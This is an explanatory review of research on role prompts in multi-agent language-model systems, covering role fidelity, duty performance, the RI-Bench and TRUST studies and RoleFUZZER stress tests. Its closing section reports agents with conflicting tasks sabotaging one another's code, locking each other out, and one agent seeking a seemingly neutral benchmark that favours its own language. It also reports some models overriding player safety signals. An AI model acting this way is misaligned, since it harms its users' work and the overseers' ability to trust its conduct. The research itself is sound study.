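# Role labels and observed behaviour in multi-agent AI systems

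## What is a prompted role, and what could it predict?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is such a model with the means to act. It can open files, run code or send messages, observe the results, and choose its next step. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and calls it repeatedly until the task is complete. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass work and messages to one another. They may all run on the same model, in which case much of the difference between them lies in the text the harness gives each one.

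The standing part of that text is the system prompt, which the model receives before any user writes to it. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) covers 407 leaked and reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors. They consist mostly of operational specification and contain far less about values or refusals. Even so, *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts in which more than 90% contained role or identity instructions.

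For example, an author agent in a small editorial office of agents might submit a summary of an experiment. The summary claims that a new method makes a program run 2.5 times as fast, but the results table further down gives 2.25. Two colleague agents read the summary and praise it. A fourth agent, which runs on the same model as the others, must then accept or reject it. Its prompt begins with "You are a skeptical reviewer".

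The builder can mean four things by this agent's "role". The role label is the bare name, "skeptical reviewer". The stance is a described attitude, such as an instruction to doubt claims until evidence supports them. Role duties are the specific acts the role requires, whether or not the prompt spells them out, such as comparing the figure in the summary with the figure in the table. Tools and permissions, which the harness controls, determine whether the agent can open the table and whether its rejection stops publication or is only logged. Whatever its label, an agent cannot check the figure without access to the table, and it has a veto if the harness requires its approval, even if it is called "assistant".

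Builders tend to change several of these at once. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits an agent that helped people reflect on their careers, for which the trial team wrote two prompts. The first called the agent a "career reflection facilitator" and had it ask one question at a time, collect at least fifteen responses and write the closing summary. The second called it a "conversation partner", limited its replies to one or two sentences, warned it against agreeing automatically and left the summary to the participant. The model stayed the same. Any difference in behaviour between the two versions could come from the label, the stance or the duties, and comparing them can't show which. Isolating the label's effect requires an unlabelled control, in which the same model does the same task with only the role label missing.

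### What the label might predict

Someone who writes "skeptical reviewer" in an agent's prompt probably expects a sharper tone, more objections, more real errors found and a harsher verdict. The agent may show some of these without the others. For example, it can write three stern paragraphs about missing references, never look at the paper's table, and still recommend acceptance.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, measured what a stated duty adds to a plain request for a review. Two open-weight models reviewed 165 submissions to a machine-learning conference, 55 of which also had versions with planted errors, 145 in all. One type of error was a number in the abstract that contradicted the results, as in the example above. The models found 12.1% of the errors under the plain request and 22.2% when a one-sentence instruction to verify was added. Their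 average scores stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10 for every group of papers, including the clear rejects, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Both models predate the strongest systems of 2026, so the detection rates may not carry over to those systems. The experiment also varied only the duty and not the label, so it doesn't show what "skeptical" would do by itself.

Even when a reviewer detects errors, the final product may not improve. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a worker model did a task, a reviewer criticised the result and the worker revised it. Reviewers that ran on the same model as the worker detected the most errors, but final accuracy did not improve.

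There is a further ambiguity in a count of errors found, since a reviewer that objects to everything will find them all. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying yes-or-no judgments, deals with this. Let *H* be the share of flawed papers to which the reviewer objects and *F* the share of sound papers to which it objects. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

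where *z* is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. The value *d′* measures how well the reviewer tells flawed papers from sound ones; *c*, the criterion, measures its reluctance to object. Suppose that the unlabelled control objects to 50% of flawed papers and 16% of sound ones. That gives a *d′* of about 1 and a *c* of about 0.5. Suppose that with the label the figures become 84% and 50%. The agent now catches many more errors, but *d′* is still 1, and only *c* has moved, to −0.5.

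The label still changes how informative each verdict is. The control is 1.7 times as likely to accept a sound paper as a flawed one (84% against 50%), while the labelled agent is 3.1 times as likely (50% against 16%). The labelled agent's objections become less informative by the same factor. So a label that doesn't improve judgment could still make acceptance more informative, provided that the shift is real and someone has measured it.

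Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found a similar pattern in decisions about whether to refuse a request. Across 13 models, the mean criterion was 0.302 with prompts that put refusal first and 0.553 with prompts that put answering first, and the difference had the same direction in every model. After accounting for the other factors, the type of prompt explained about 29% of the remaining variance in the criterion and 8% in *d′*. This is only an analogy for a reviewer of papers, but it gives a specific reason to suspect that "skeptical" will change how readily an agent objects more than how well it picks its objections.

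### Why a role prompt sets only a starting point

How a prompt acts on a model explains why a label can move one outcome and leave another alone. The harness first joins everything the agent is to see into one sequence: the system prompt, the task, the submission, the colleagues' praise and the output of any tool. Software splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the harness picks one and appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer sequence. The next token therefore comes from a distribution

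*P*(*x*ₜ | *r*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁; *θ*),

in which *r* is the role text, the *x*'s are all the other text so far, including the agent's own half-written review, and *θ* stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed. The unlabelled control draws from the same expression without *r*.

The role text is therefore one of many conditions that affect the model's output. It may make the word "unsupported" more likely in the review, but it does not ensure that the model compares 2.5 with 2.25, and it does not change *θ*. If the builder deletes the label, it can affect later output only through sentences the agent has already written.

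Models differ in how much later text weakens the effect of the opening text. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built 1,080 scenarios with instructions that no reply could satisfy together, and used code to determine which instruction each reply followed. In most conflicts, every Qwen model they ran followed a later line over a policy at the start of the system message. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted at all. These instructions directly contradicted each other on matters such as the spelling of a field name, whereas two compliments from colleagues do not instruct the reviewer to accept anything.

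However, later text can change how strict a checker is without contradicting its instructions. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), three models checked mathematical solutions that humans had verified as correct. In some runs, the context already included a completed exchange in which the model had audited and repaired a different solution. This lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with a filler exchange of equal length, even though the current task was byte-identical. Again, the criterion shifted with no detectable change in *d′*, though the test for *d′* was only half as sensitive.

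### Traces of a role inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can also look for the role in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes each token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. Persona vectors, a technique from 2025 that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises, are directions in this space. To get one, researchers average the activations over responses that show a trait and subtract the average over responses that do not. Adding the vector during generation strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also use the vector to monitor the trait.

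Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to 275 roles in three open models. For each role, they wrote five system prompts, collected answers to 240 questions, kept the answers that a judge model rated as expressing the role, and averaged the activations. The main axis of variation ran from ghosts and bards to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, with the model's default Assistant persona near the evaluator end. If "reviewer" is already this close to the default, adding the word to a prompt probably changes the model little, and whether the agent is hard to please depends more on "skeptical" and the rest of the prompt. This is an inference from where the roles lie on the axis, since Lu and colleagues did not test groups of reviewer agents.

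In conversations without a system prompt, the content of the latest user message predicted much of where the next response fell on the axis (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77). Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training, the stage of training that produces the helpful Assistant, ties a model only loosely to that persona. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes two copies of a model arguing over whether they are conscious. The model's internal representations of what is factual flipped back and forth as it played each side, although its weights stayed the same.

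A role prompt leaves an identifiable mark on a model's activations. Working with two small models and six occupations, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues subtracted the activations under the default prompt from those under a role prompt, on the same questions. The resulting direction was nearly the same across thirty repetitions, and even the directions for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law were clearly distinct. The role does not always show in the answers, however. On the Qwen model, a judge found it fully expressed in 80% of answers to questions from the occupation's own field and in about 26% of answers to other questions, though full expression is a strict standard when the occupation has little bearing on the question. The activations still reflected the role on those other questions. Such findings may also be limited by language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages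 in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the similarity of the Assistant Axis to its English version ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, where 1 would mean the same direction.

### Where role labels came from, and how people read them

The practice spread before anyone had made these measurements. Four frameworks from 2023, all described by van Duijn and colleagues, set the pattern. CAMEL gave two agents complementary roles and prompts meant to keep them in character while they solved a task together. MetaGPT imitated a software company, with a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a tester who passed structured documents from one to the next. ChatDev split development into phases, each a series of short conversations between an instructor and an assistant. AutoGen let developers define their own agents and patterns of conversation.

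In these systems, the role label came with a procedure. MetaGPT's architect, for example, had to turn a requirements document into a design. We can therefore learn little about the effect of the name "architect" from such a team's good results. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a gain may come from the collaboration, the protocol, the wording of the role prompts or simply the extra computation that several agents use.

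Suppose the editorial office's log reads "Skeptical reviewer: accepted". The label "Skeptical reviewer" can be read as an instruction, which records what the builder asked for. It can also be read as a forecast that this agent will behave differently from the same model without the label, which an unlabelled control can test. Or it can be read as a description of character, meaning a tendency that persists across tasks, wordings and the other agents it works with. A reader of the log could easily take the label as a description of character, although the builder has only given an instruction.

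Software can also treat roles as separate agents. *Symphony-Coord* (2026) runs five role prompts on a single DeepSeek model, and its router, which decides which agent gets a task, treats each one as a candidate. That is reasonable if the router then compares their results, but a person who sees only the five names can't make that comparison.

### The case for expecting roles to work

There are good reasons to expect a role to affect a model's behaviour. Models learn from text in which reviewers write like reviewers and engineers like engineers, and post-training teaches them to follow instructions. A short label may therefore elicit a way of working that would take pages to specify. Van Duijn and colleagues add that models often have abilities they do not use unprompted. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, the older model GPT-4-turbo made fatal errors in every trial until its harness had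 it reason about its partner and verify its moves. By the same logic, a reviewer that overlooks the table may be able to read it once its role includes the comparison.

The best quantitative evidence for this view comes from Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took tasks that real users had given to chatbots along with a role, wrote a version of each without the role, and compared eight models' answers to the two versions. With the role, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on expert depth and on a second measure, which covered following the right procedure and delivering a complete product. Four models gained 18 to 20 percentage points on expert depth. The gains remained after they corrected for length.

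The same roles reduced compliance with explicit rules, such as a word limit, a forbidden keyword or a fixed closing phrase, by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. Such rules matter when, for example, a reviewer must end with exactly "accept" or "reject" so that the harness can act on the verdict.

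## How closely do agents keep to the roles they are given?

Researchers measure how well an agent keeps to its assigned stance separately from how well it carries out its duties. Role fidelity is how fully an agent's output shows the stance its role assigns, and a reader can judge it from the output alone. Role integrity is how well an agent carries out its role's duties when it uses material from other agents. Judging role integrity also requires knowing what the agent received and whether different material would have changed its answer.

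### Advocates that argue the other side

The most detailed measurements of stance come from TRUST, a system that grades political statements. Three advocate agents, one critical, one balanced and one charitable, each score a statement and give written reasons, and a fixed rule turns the scores into a grade from A to E. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) tested whether the grade draws on different points of view, as the three advocates are meant to ensure.

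Dietrich, who built the system, ran each of the three advocates five times on 30 English statements about matters such as the minimum wage, rent control and tariffs, producing 450 texts. A separate model, Mistral Large, classified each text as trying to legitimise the statement, delegitimise it or do neither. The classification matched the assigned role for 80% of the critical advocate's texts, 89% of the balanced advocate's and 10% of the charitable advocate's. Random guessing would have given 33%.

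To describe the failures, Dietrich places the roles on a line, with critical at −1, balanced at 0 and charitable at +1. Expected Drift Distance is the average number of steps between the role an advocate had, *r*, and the role the classifier saw, *r̂*:

EDD = (1/*N*) Σ |*r̂* − *r*|.

The Directional Drift Index is the same average with the signs kept, so a negative value means movement towards the critical end. The Role Drift Index covers only the charitable texts that failed. It is 0.5 if they all came out balanced and 1 if they all came out critical. The last measure, Entropy-based Role Stability, is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where each *p* is the share of texts that the classifier put in one role. It is 0 when every text gets the same classification and about 1.10 when the three roles are equally common. Each text stands alone, so despite their names, these measures do not track role drift that grows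 over a conversation.

The charitable advocate was supposed to speak up for a statement, but nearly half of its 150 texts argued against it. The texts had a mean distance of 1.36, or 204 steps in total. Fifteen were charitable and added no steps. The other 135 were either balanced, one step away, or critical, two steps away. If *b* is the number of balanced texts and *k* the number of critical ones, then *b* + *k* = 135 and *b* + 2*k* = 204, so *k* = 69 and *b* = 66. Dietrich's list of classifications has the same split. The Role Drift Index is 204/270, or 0.76, and the entropy is 0.95. The entropy is easy to misread, since an advocate that wrote only critical texts would score 0, the same as one that wrote only charitable texts.

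The three percentages don't separate the effect of the role from that of the model, because each role ran on a different model. The critical advocate ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the balanced one on GPT-5.2 and the charitable one on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody ran the same models without a role. Some of the balanced advocate's 89% may also come from a verbal habit of GPT-5.2, which used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" in nearly all its texts. The classifier's instructions define a balanced text as one that concentrates on whether the statement is verifiable.

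### When the facts contradict the role

The charitable advocate's 10% does not mean that it ignored its prompt, because the prompt contained instructions that could conflict. Before any advocate writes, Gemini 2.5 Flash fact-checks the statement five times, and Mistral Large merges the results, keeping what at least two of the checks contain. The advocate receives this report together with its role. The baseline prompt, which produced the figures above, asked the charitable advocate to give the benefit of the doubt, but it also told all the advocates that the fact-check always takes precedence. Dietrich describes this rule as ranking fact-checks above the role. When the report contradicted a statement, a charitable advocate that wrote critically was following this rule instead of the instruction to give the benefit of the doubt.

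Dietrich then wrote a second version, the symmetric prompt, which tells the advocate to look for a valid core or an understandable intention in the statement even when the fact-check contradicts it. With this prompt, 39% of Claude's texts were charitable, up from 10%. The new wording probably accounts for much of the increase, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier texts came from runs of the whole pipeline and the later ones from runs of the charitable advocate alone.

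The 39% figure for charitable texts is very likely right, although the paper's breakdowns don't all agree. One breakdown, by the factual score that the advocate gave the statement, adds up to 62 charitable texts out of 150, or 41%. Another of the same kind adds up to 58, or 38.7%, as does one by type of statement. A count of 58 also reproduces the reported mean distance of 0.993, while 62 gives about 0.79. The reported distance implies that the other 92 texts were 35 balanced and 57 critical. That is 31 fewer balanced texts than in the baseline runs but only 12 fewer critical ones, so the new prompt moved many lukewarm texts to the charitable side but left most of the reversals in place.

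The texts that kept the role differ from those that lost it in how the advocate judged the facts. Each advocate scores the statement's factual quality from −2 to +2. Under the symmetric prompt, Claude wrote charitably in all 40 texts it scored +1, in 18 of the 35 it scored 0 and in none of the 75 it scored −1. In separate runs, Gemini's critical advocate was critical in all 22 texts it scored −2, in 78% of the 72 it scored −1 and in none of the 56 it scored 0 or higher. Dietrich calls this Epistemic Role Override, meaning that the model follows its judgment of the facts when that conflicts with its role.

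The data do not support Dietrich's claim that the charitable role is more fragile than the critical role. Dietrich bases this on statements scored −1, where the charitable role failed completely and the critical role survived 78% of the time. But a score of −1 means that the facts count against the statement, which makes the critical advocate's job easy. The fair comparison for the charitable role at −1 is the critical role at +1, which also failed completely.

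A more serious difficulty is that the advocate assigns the scores itself, in the same output as its reasons, so the pattern shows that two parts of one answer agree, which doesn't establish that the fact-check caused the stance. Better evidence comes from runs in which Dietrich changed the fact-checker. On 30 German statements, Perplexity's model found an average of 2.5 contradictions per statement and Gemini found 1.3. Claude was charitable in 33% of texts when it had Perplexity's reports and in 48% when it had Gemini's. On the English statements, however, Claude was charitable more often with Perplexity's reports (45%) than with Gemini's (39%), a difference small enough to be chance.

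The override also varies by model. With the symmetric prompt and the same English statements, Mistral Large was charitable in 96 of 144 texts (67%), and in 31% of those where it had scored the facts at −1. Most of the other texts were balanced (33) rather than critical (15). Its apparently large advantage over Claude is uncertain because Mistral Large was also the classifier and so graded its own work. The significance tests count five runs on one statement as five separate statements, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. All the results come from one author and one pipeline, and the classifier was developed on the same statements that it then judged, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. The tendency to follow the facts over a role that contradicts them seems more likely to generalise, and it would often be welcome in a reviewer.

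### An adversary that votes yes

Votes measure an agent's stance more crudely than prose does, but they rely less on a classifier. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) ran 40 assemblies in which agents drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents. One model played every persona in a session, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a communitarian. Half of the sessions had an authoritarian antagonist, nicknamed the Hegemon, which could consult three texts on authoritarian constitutionalism. At the end, each debater voted for or against every point of the draft.

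The Hegemon voted against 25.4% of the points overall, but that average describes none of the models well. It voted against 94% of the points with GLM-4.5-Air and none with Mistral Small 3.2 or Elephant Alpha, a model whose developer was undisclosed. The libertarian persona's share of votes against also varied, from 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero with Elephant Alpha.

The Hegemons played by Mistral Small and Elephant Alpha never took on their assigned role. In the first phase of Ricaud and Galushko's debate, every debater wrote its proposals without seeing anyone else's, and these Hegemons already wrote proposals that looked like those of the cooperative personas. Their agreeableness therefore didn't come from giving in to social pressure during the debate. Anyone who studies how skeptical agents behave under peer pressure should first check whether the agents took on the skeptical role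 at all.

The extreme rates are based on little data, since the 94% comes from two sessions and Mistral Small's zero from four. The models are also small or older. A high rate of votes against, like a reviewer's count of objections, is only partial evidence that an agent played its role well.

Mistral Large was the better charitable advocate in Dietrich's test, while Mistral Small was a very poor adversary. These are different models, so the comparison proves nothing by itself. But a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would also keep to friendly roles well and hostile ones badly. Only a control without role labels could distinguish that tendency from obedience to the role.

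Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *RoleFUZZER*, looked for failures more systematically, though with simulated users instead of other agents. Their method comes from fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many generated inputs to find the ones that break it. Here the program is a model with a role specification, which consists of a description, a situation and four principles. A tutor, for example, must protect academic integrity, so it must not give complete solutions. One model plans scenarios, and another plays a user whose goal conflicts with a principle, such as a student whose assignment is due in an hour. A monitor model rejects implausible user messages, and a judge model scores each reply against all four principles. The planner keeps a grid of 64 cells, each combining a kind of request, a conversational strategy and a principle, and directs new scenarios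 to the least-tested cells.

The study used 240 eight-turn conversations for each of five roles and three models. These covered at least 89% of the grid, whereas a planner that only invented difficult users covered 39% to 69% and found fewer kinds of violation. The models failed most often when a principle required them to withhold help the user was asking for. Because the method is designed to find failures, it can show where models depart from a role but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

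One of the five roles was a game antagonist, which had to stay in character and remain menacing but also respect the player's safety signals. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B-it, stayed in character but overrode the signals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character. A single score for "staying in role" would have treated these as the same failure.

### Why a correct verdict does not show that the duty was done

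An agent's writing shows its stance more clearly than it shows whether the agent is carrying out its duties. For example, the area chair of a machine-learning conference reads four reviews of a paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it. The chair is supposed to weigh the reviewers' arguments, but counting their votes is easier and leads to the same recommendation whenever the majority is right.

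In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 119 submissions to the conference ICLR on which the human reviewers had split three to one. The agents' decisions agreed with the conference's in 76% to 78% of cases. The majority of the reviewers agreed with the conference in 78% of cases, so a chair that only counted votes would have done as well. Xie and colleagues then moved the detailed reviews from the majority to the lone dissenter. Under the plainer of their two prompts, 691 of 711 pairs of decisions stayed the same. We can't tell from the decisions whether the agents were counting votes or had read the papers and come to agree with the majority.

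RI-Bench, their benchmark, gets around this by constructing material for which the duty and the easy shortcut lead to different outputs. It changes one thing in what the senior agent receives, keeps the case the same, and looks at how the output responds. Its cases come from the public records of three institutions whose rules say what the senior role owes to the material below it:

- **Peer review at ICLR.** An area-chair agent reads a paper, its reviews and the authors' reply, and writes a recommendation. A program-chair agent then reads all of this and decides. Their duty is to weigh the arguments. In the control version, three detailed reviews favour the conference's real decision and one vague review opposes it. In the adversarial version, three vague reviews oppose the real decision and one detailed review favours it.
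- **The United States Supreme Court.** A judge agent reads the record of a real case with excerpts from both sides' oral arguments and writes a ruling. Its duty is to verify what counsel assert. The excerpts of one side contain a planted error about the procedure, usually about what the lower court decided, while the record has it right. The error appears once on the winning side and once on the losing side.
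- **Select committees of the UK Parliament.** A committee-chair agent turns written evidence into a report. Its duty is to relay the evidence together with its limits. Xie and colleagues rewrote one claim from each of two opposed witnesses so that it carried two limitations, such as a small sample and a restricted period.

Eight models from 2026 played the senior roles in 12,392 episodes. Each agent could list, search and read the files in a folder. The plain prompt gave the agent its role title and task, and the obligation prompt added a list of duties. The program chair, for example, had a duty to override a recommendation that merely tallied votes.

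### Weighing: how far do chairs follow a vague majority?

Program chairs given only their role's title followed the majority of vague reviews against the conference's real decision in 457 of 944 cases, or 48%. When their duties were also listed, they did so in 28%. Not all of this is deference to the majority, since an agent that read the paper carefully might disagree with the conference for good reasons. Xie and colleagues therefore had the same models decide from the paper without reviews or an author reply, and the models disagreed with the conference in 31% of cases. The majority of vague reviews therefore accounts for about 17 points of the 48%. It accounts for none of the 28%, which is slightly below the paper-only rate.

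Claude Opus 5 followed the majority exactly as often as it would have disagreed with the conference anyway, while GLM-5.3 followed it 47 percentage points more often.

Removing every numerical score from the reviews barely changed the agents' behaviour, so the influence came from the text. When two detailed reviews faced two vague ones, agents leaned towards the detailed side, whichever way it argued, so they could evidently tell the difference. But in a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, the rate at which agents followed a vague majority over one detailed review rose from 28% with two vague reviews to 53% with three and 62% with four. A large enough majority therefore outweighed the difference in quality.

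Whether that is a failure depends on whether the dissenter was right, and a small pilot gives some reason to doubt it. Two machine learning specialists checked the reviews of four papers point by point. Both found the lone dissenter's claims accurate more often than those of a majority reviewer. But when they compared the two sides as a whole, one judged the majority better grounded on all four papers and the other on three. Four papers are too few to settle much, but the 48% should not be read as an error rate.

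The program chair rarely disagreed with the area chair. When given only its title, it agreed in 933 of 944 adversarial cases. When given a list of duties that included an explicit instruction to decide independently, it agreed in 891 of 939, and one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accounted for 28 of the 48 disagreements. Both chairs read the same paper and the same reviews, so they would agree fairly often even if neither deferred to the other. Still, adding a program chair by title alone gives almost no protection against a careless area chair.

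### Verifying and relaying

The planted legal errors did much less damage. Judges repeated the false fact as true in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. This is the only duty that all eight models performed well, but the reason is unclear. The cases are real Supreme Court cases, so a model may remember what the lower court decided without checking the record. The task also asked every judge, with or without the list of duties, to begin by stating the procedural history and the lower court's decision. That request nearly spells out the duty, because it directs the agent to the fact that counsel had misstated. By contrast, the plain prompt for area chairs gives no instructions on how to treat a vague review.

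Most judges stated the correct fact without mentioning that counsel had got it wrong. Judges named and rejected the error in 9% of rulings when given only the title, and in 25% when the duties were listed. Claude Opus 5 went from 53% to 84%, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at zero. All of these rulings are equally correct about the fact, but those that name the error are more useful to someone deciding whether to trust that lawyer's other claims.

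Committee chairs who cited one of the rewritten claims left out both of its limitations 47% of the time when prompted with the title and 33% of the time when prompted with the duties. In those cases, the report presented as plain fact a finding that the witness had qualified twice. The omission rate also fell, from 46% to 33%, among the 723 claims that appeared under both prompts, so the improvement isn't a side effect of citing different claims.

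The table shows Xie and colleagues' rates for each model, in per cent. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the role title alone and the second is for the title with a list of duties. Single figures are for the title alone.

| Model | Follows the vague majority | Points above its paper-only rate | Repeats the planted error | Drops both limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 → 19 | 0 | 2 | 20 → 20 |
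| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 → 25 | 16 | 0 | 34 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47 → 30 | 8 | 1 | 44 → 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50 → 36 | 14 | 3 | 45 → 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 71 → 33 | 47 | 5 | 57 → 34 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43 → 23 | 14 | 7 | 65 → 42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66 → 27 | 24 | 4 | 60 → 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38 → 29 | 17 | 2 | 48 → 29 |

General ability predicts these results poorly. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten evaluations, but last on average across the three duties when given only a title. Success at one duty also does not imply success at another. When its duties were listed, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B followed the majority far less often but left out as many limitations as it had without the list.

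### What does a list of duties change?

Listing the duties helped most models, much as the instruction to verify had helped Alharbi's reviewers. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed on weighing and relaying, where it had failed least without the list. But the list also affected cases that needed no correction. In the control version, where three detailed reviews supported the conference's decision, chairs followed the majority 99% of the time without the list and 91% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol followed it 84% of the time with the list.

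So the chairs clearly became less willing to follow any majority, good or bad. In the signal detection terms used earlier for reviewers, let *H* be the rate at which chairs follow the detailed majority and *F* the rate at which they follow the vague one. The criterion *c*, here the reluctance to follow, rises from about −1.1 to −0.4. The sensitivity *d′*, which measures how well the chairs tell the two majorities apart, falls from about 2.4 to 1.9. That fall is unreliable, because *d′* changes sharply when a rate is close to 100%, and the plain gap between *H* and *F* widened from 51 to 63 points. It is therefore unclear whether the chairs' judgment improved.

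RI-Bench has no unlabelled control, since even its plain prompt tells the agent that it is an area chair or a judge, so it leaves open whether the title affects the agent's behaviour. Xie and colleagues also had no matched version without a hierarchy. They wrote the subordinate material in advance, so a chair could not ask a reviewer a follow-up question, as a human chair might.

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the legal and parliamentary cases and had to support each judgment with an exact quotation. Three human annotators checked a sample and often disagreed with one another. A majority of them confirmed the error in only 5 of the 15 sampled rulings that the model had scored as repeating it, so the true rate may be lower than 2.9%. In the parliamentary reports, the share of cited claims that had lost both limitations ranged from 14% to 85%, depending on the annotator. By one annotator's judgments,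 listing the duties had no benefit in either setting. Comparisons between models under one consistent reading are therefore more informative than any absolute rate.

Logs of which files the agents opened are not enough to determine how closely they kept to their roles. The median agent opened every file in its folder, so most failures happened after the agent had access to everything it needed. A log can show whether a chair opened the dissenting review, but not whether the chair gave it any weight.

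### The same model in a different harness

Some of what looks like a model's character may come from its harness, the software around it. Xie and colleagues reran two models on 20 difficult cases from each institution, keeping the prompts and files the same but changing the harness. The main experiment used Pi, which runs a loop in which the agent reads and searches files. In the rerun, GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's Codex and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used DeepSeek's own harness.

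Sol's average over the three duties changed by only 3 points, rising with the title alone and falling with the duties listed. Sol did better at weighing and worse at relaying under Codex. But repeating Sol's runs under pi had changed the average by 8 to 12 points, so these results don't show whether the harness had an effect.

Listing the duties in the prompt raised DeepSeek's average by 2 points under the pi harness, which could be chance, and by 26 points under DeepSeek's own harness. Most of the difference was in relaying. With the duties listed, the model kept at least one limitation in 69% of cited claims under its own harness and in 27% under pi. The harnesses also differed in how they confined the agent to its folder, and 20 cases is a small sample. Even so, if the same prompt can have a large effect on a model in one harness and almost none in another, testing a role prompt in one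 harness is a poor guide to its effect in another.

### How often do builders record role failures?

Controlled tests show that role failures can happen, and records from real projects might show how common they are. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, classifies failures of multi-agent systems using annotated traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote and did. Xie and colleagues point out that such audits can detect violations of a role specification, but only after the fact and without changing what the agent received. The audits therefore have the same difficulty with a chair who happened to reach the right verdict by counting.

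Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed issues from the bug trackers of 21 open-source projects, including MetaGPT, ChatDev, AutoGen and CAMEL. They used a model and then manual review to pick out the 944 that concerned several agents working together. Of these, 22% were problems of orchestration and execution, 14.7% were problems of memory and state, and 3.8% (36 reports) were role issues.

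All 36 role-related errors were software faults by the definitions that Rehman and colleagues give. Thirty were errors in role assignment, in which the mechanism that hands out roles failed to produce a valid one. In a CAMEL report, for example, the process stopped because the compatibility scores for a role were too low. The other six were wrong role tags in a log, such as a user's message stored as the assistant's, while the agents ran correctly. Neither type covers an agent that had the right role and neglected it, so the count doesn't show that agents rarely depart from their roles.

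Some reports of agents neglecting their duties appear under other headings. One CrewAI user complained that the manager agent did not seem to delegate queries to the other agents. Delegating is a manager's job, but Rehman and colleagues filed the report under agent selection, within orchestration. They assigned each report to a single category, so this one could not also count as a role issue.

Bug trackers also contain only the problems somebody noticed. People report agents that crash or loop forever. But when a reviewer agent approves a summary of a table without opening the table, it still returns a verdict in the right format, and the run ends normally. Nobody has a reason to open an issue unless they later compare the summary with the table.

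## How do an agent's goals change the way it plays its role?

A skeptical reviewer usually has other instructions besides its role, such as to clear the queue by the end of the day or keep the project moving. Raising an objection then fits the role but delays the project, and the word "skeptical" doesn't specify how much delay a doubtful figure justifies. The prompt for Dietrich's charitable advocate contained a similar conflict and ranked the fact-check above the role.

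An agent can get a goal in several ways. A builder can state one in the prompt, such as "finish today". A table of payoffs can imply one, for instance by giving a reviewer agent a point for every accepted paper. Such payoffs are only text that the model reads, unlike rewards in training, which change the model's weights before it has any role. A goal can also come from the agent's relations with others. If the prompt mentions that a paper's author will soon decide whether the reviewer keeps its post, the reviewer has a reason to please the author, even though nobody has told it to.

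### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which no outcome could satisfy every agent's instructions. Three instances of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python backend in a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model. The agents also shared a harness, so the target language was the only difference the experimenters built in.

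The agents soon ran into one another's changes. With every model, they quickly assumed the interference was deliberate and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce that all three accepted, while the rest were never settled.

Mythos 5 agents ended the conflict in a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In many of the successful episodes, the agents realised that their instructions conflicted, removed their harmful code, apologised in writing and asked for a human to step in.

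The 98% overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. Some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, count as truces even though one agent first won by force and then reversed the lockout. A truce could also mean that an agent abandoned its user's task. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up their versions. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust.

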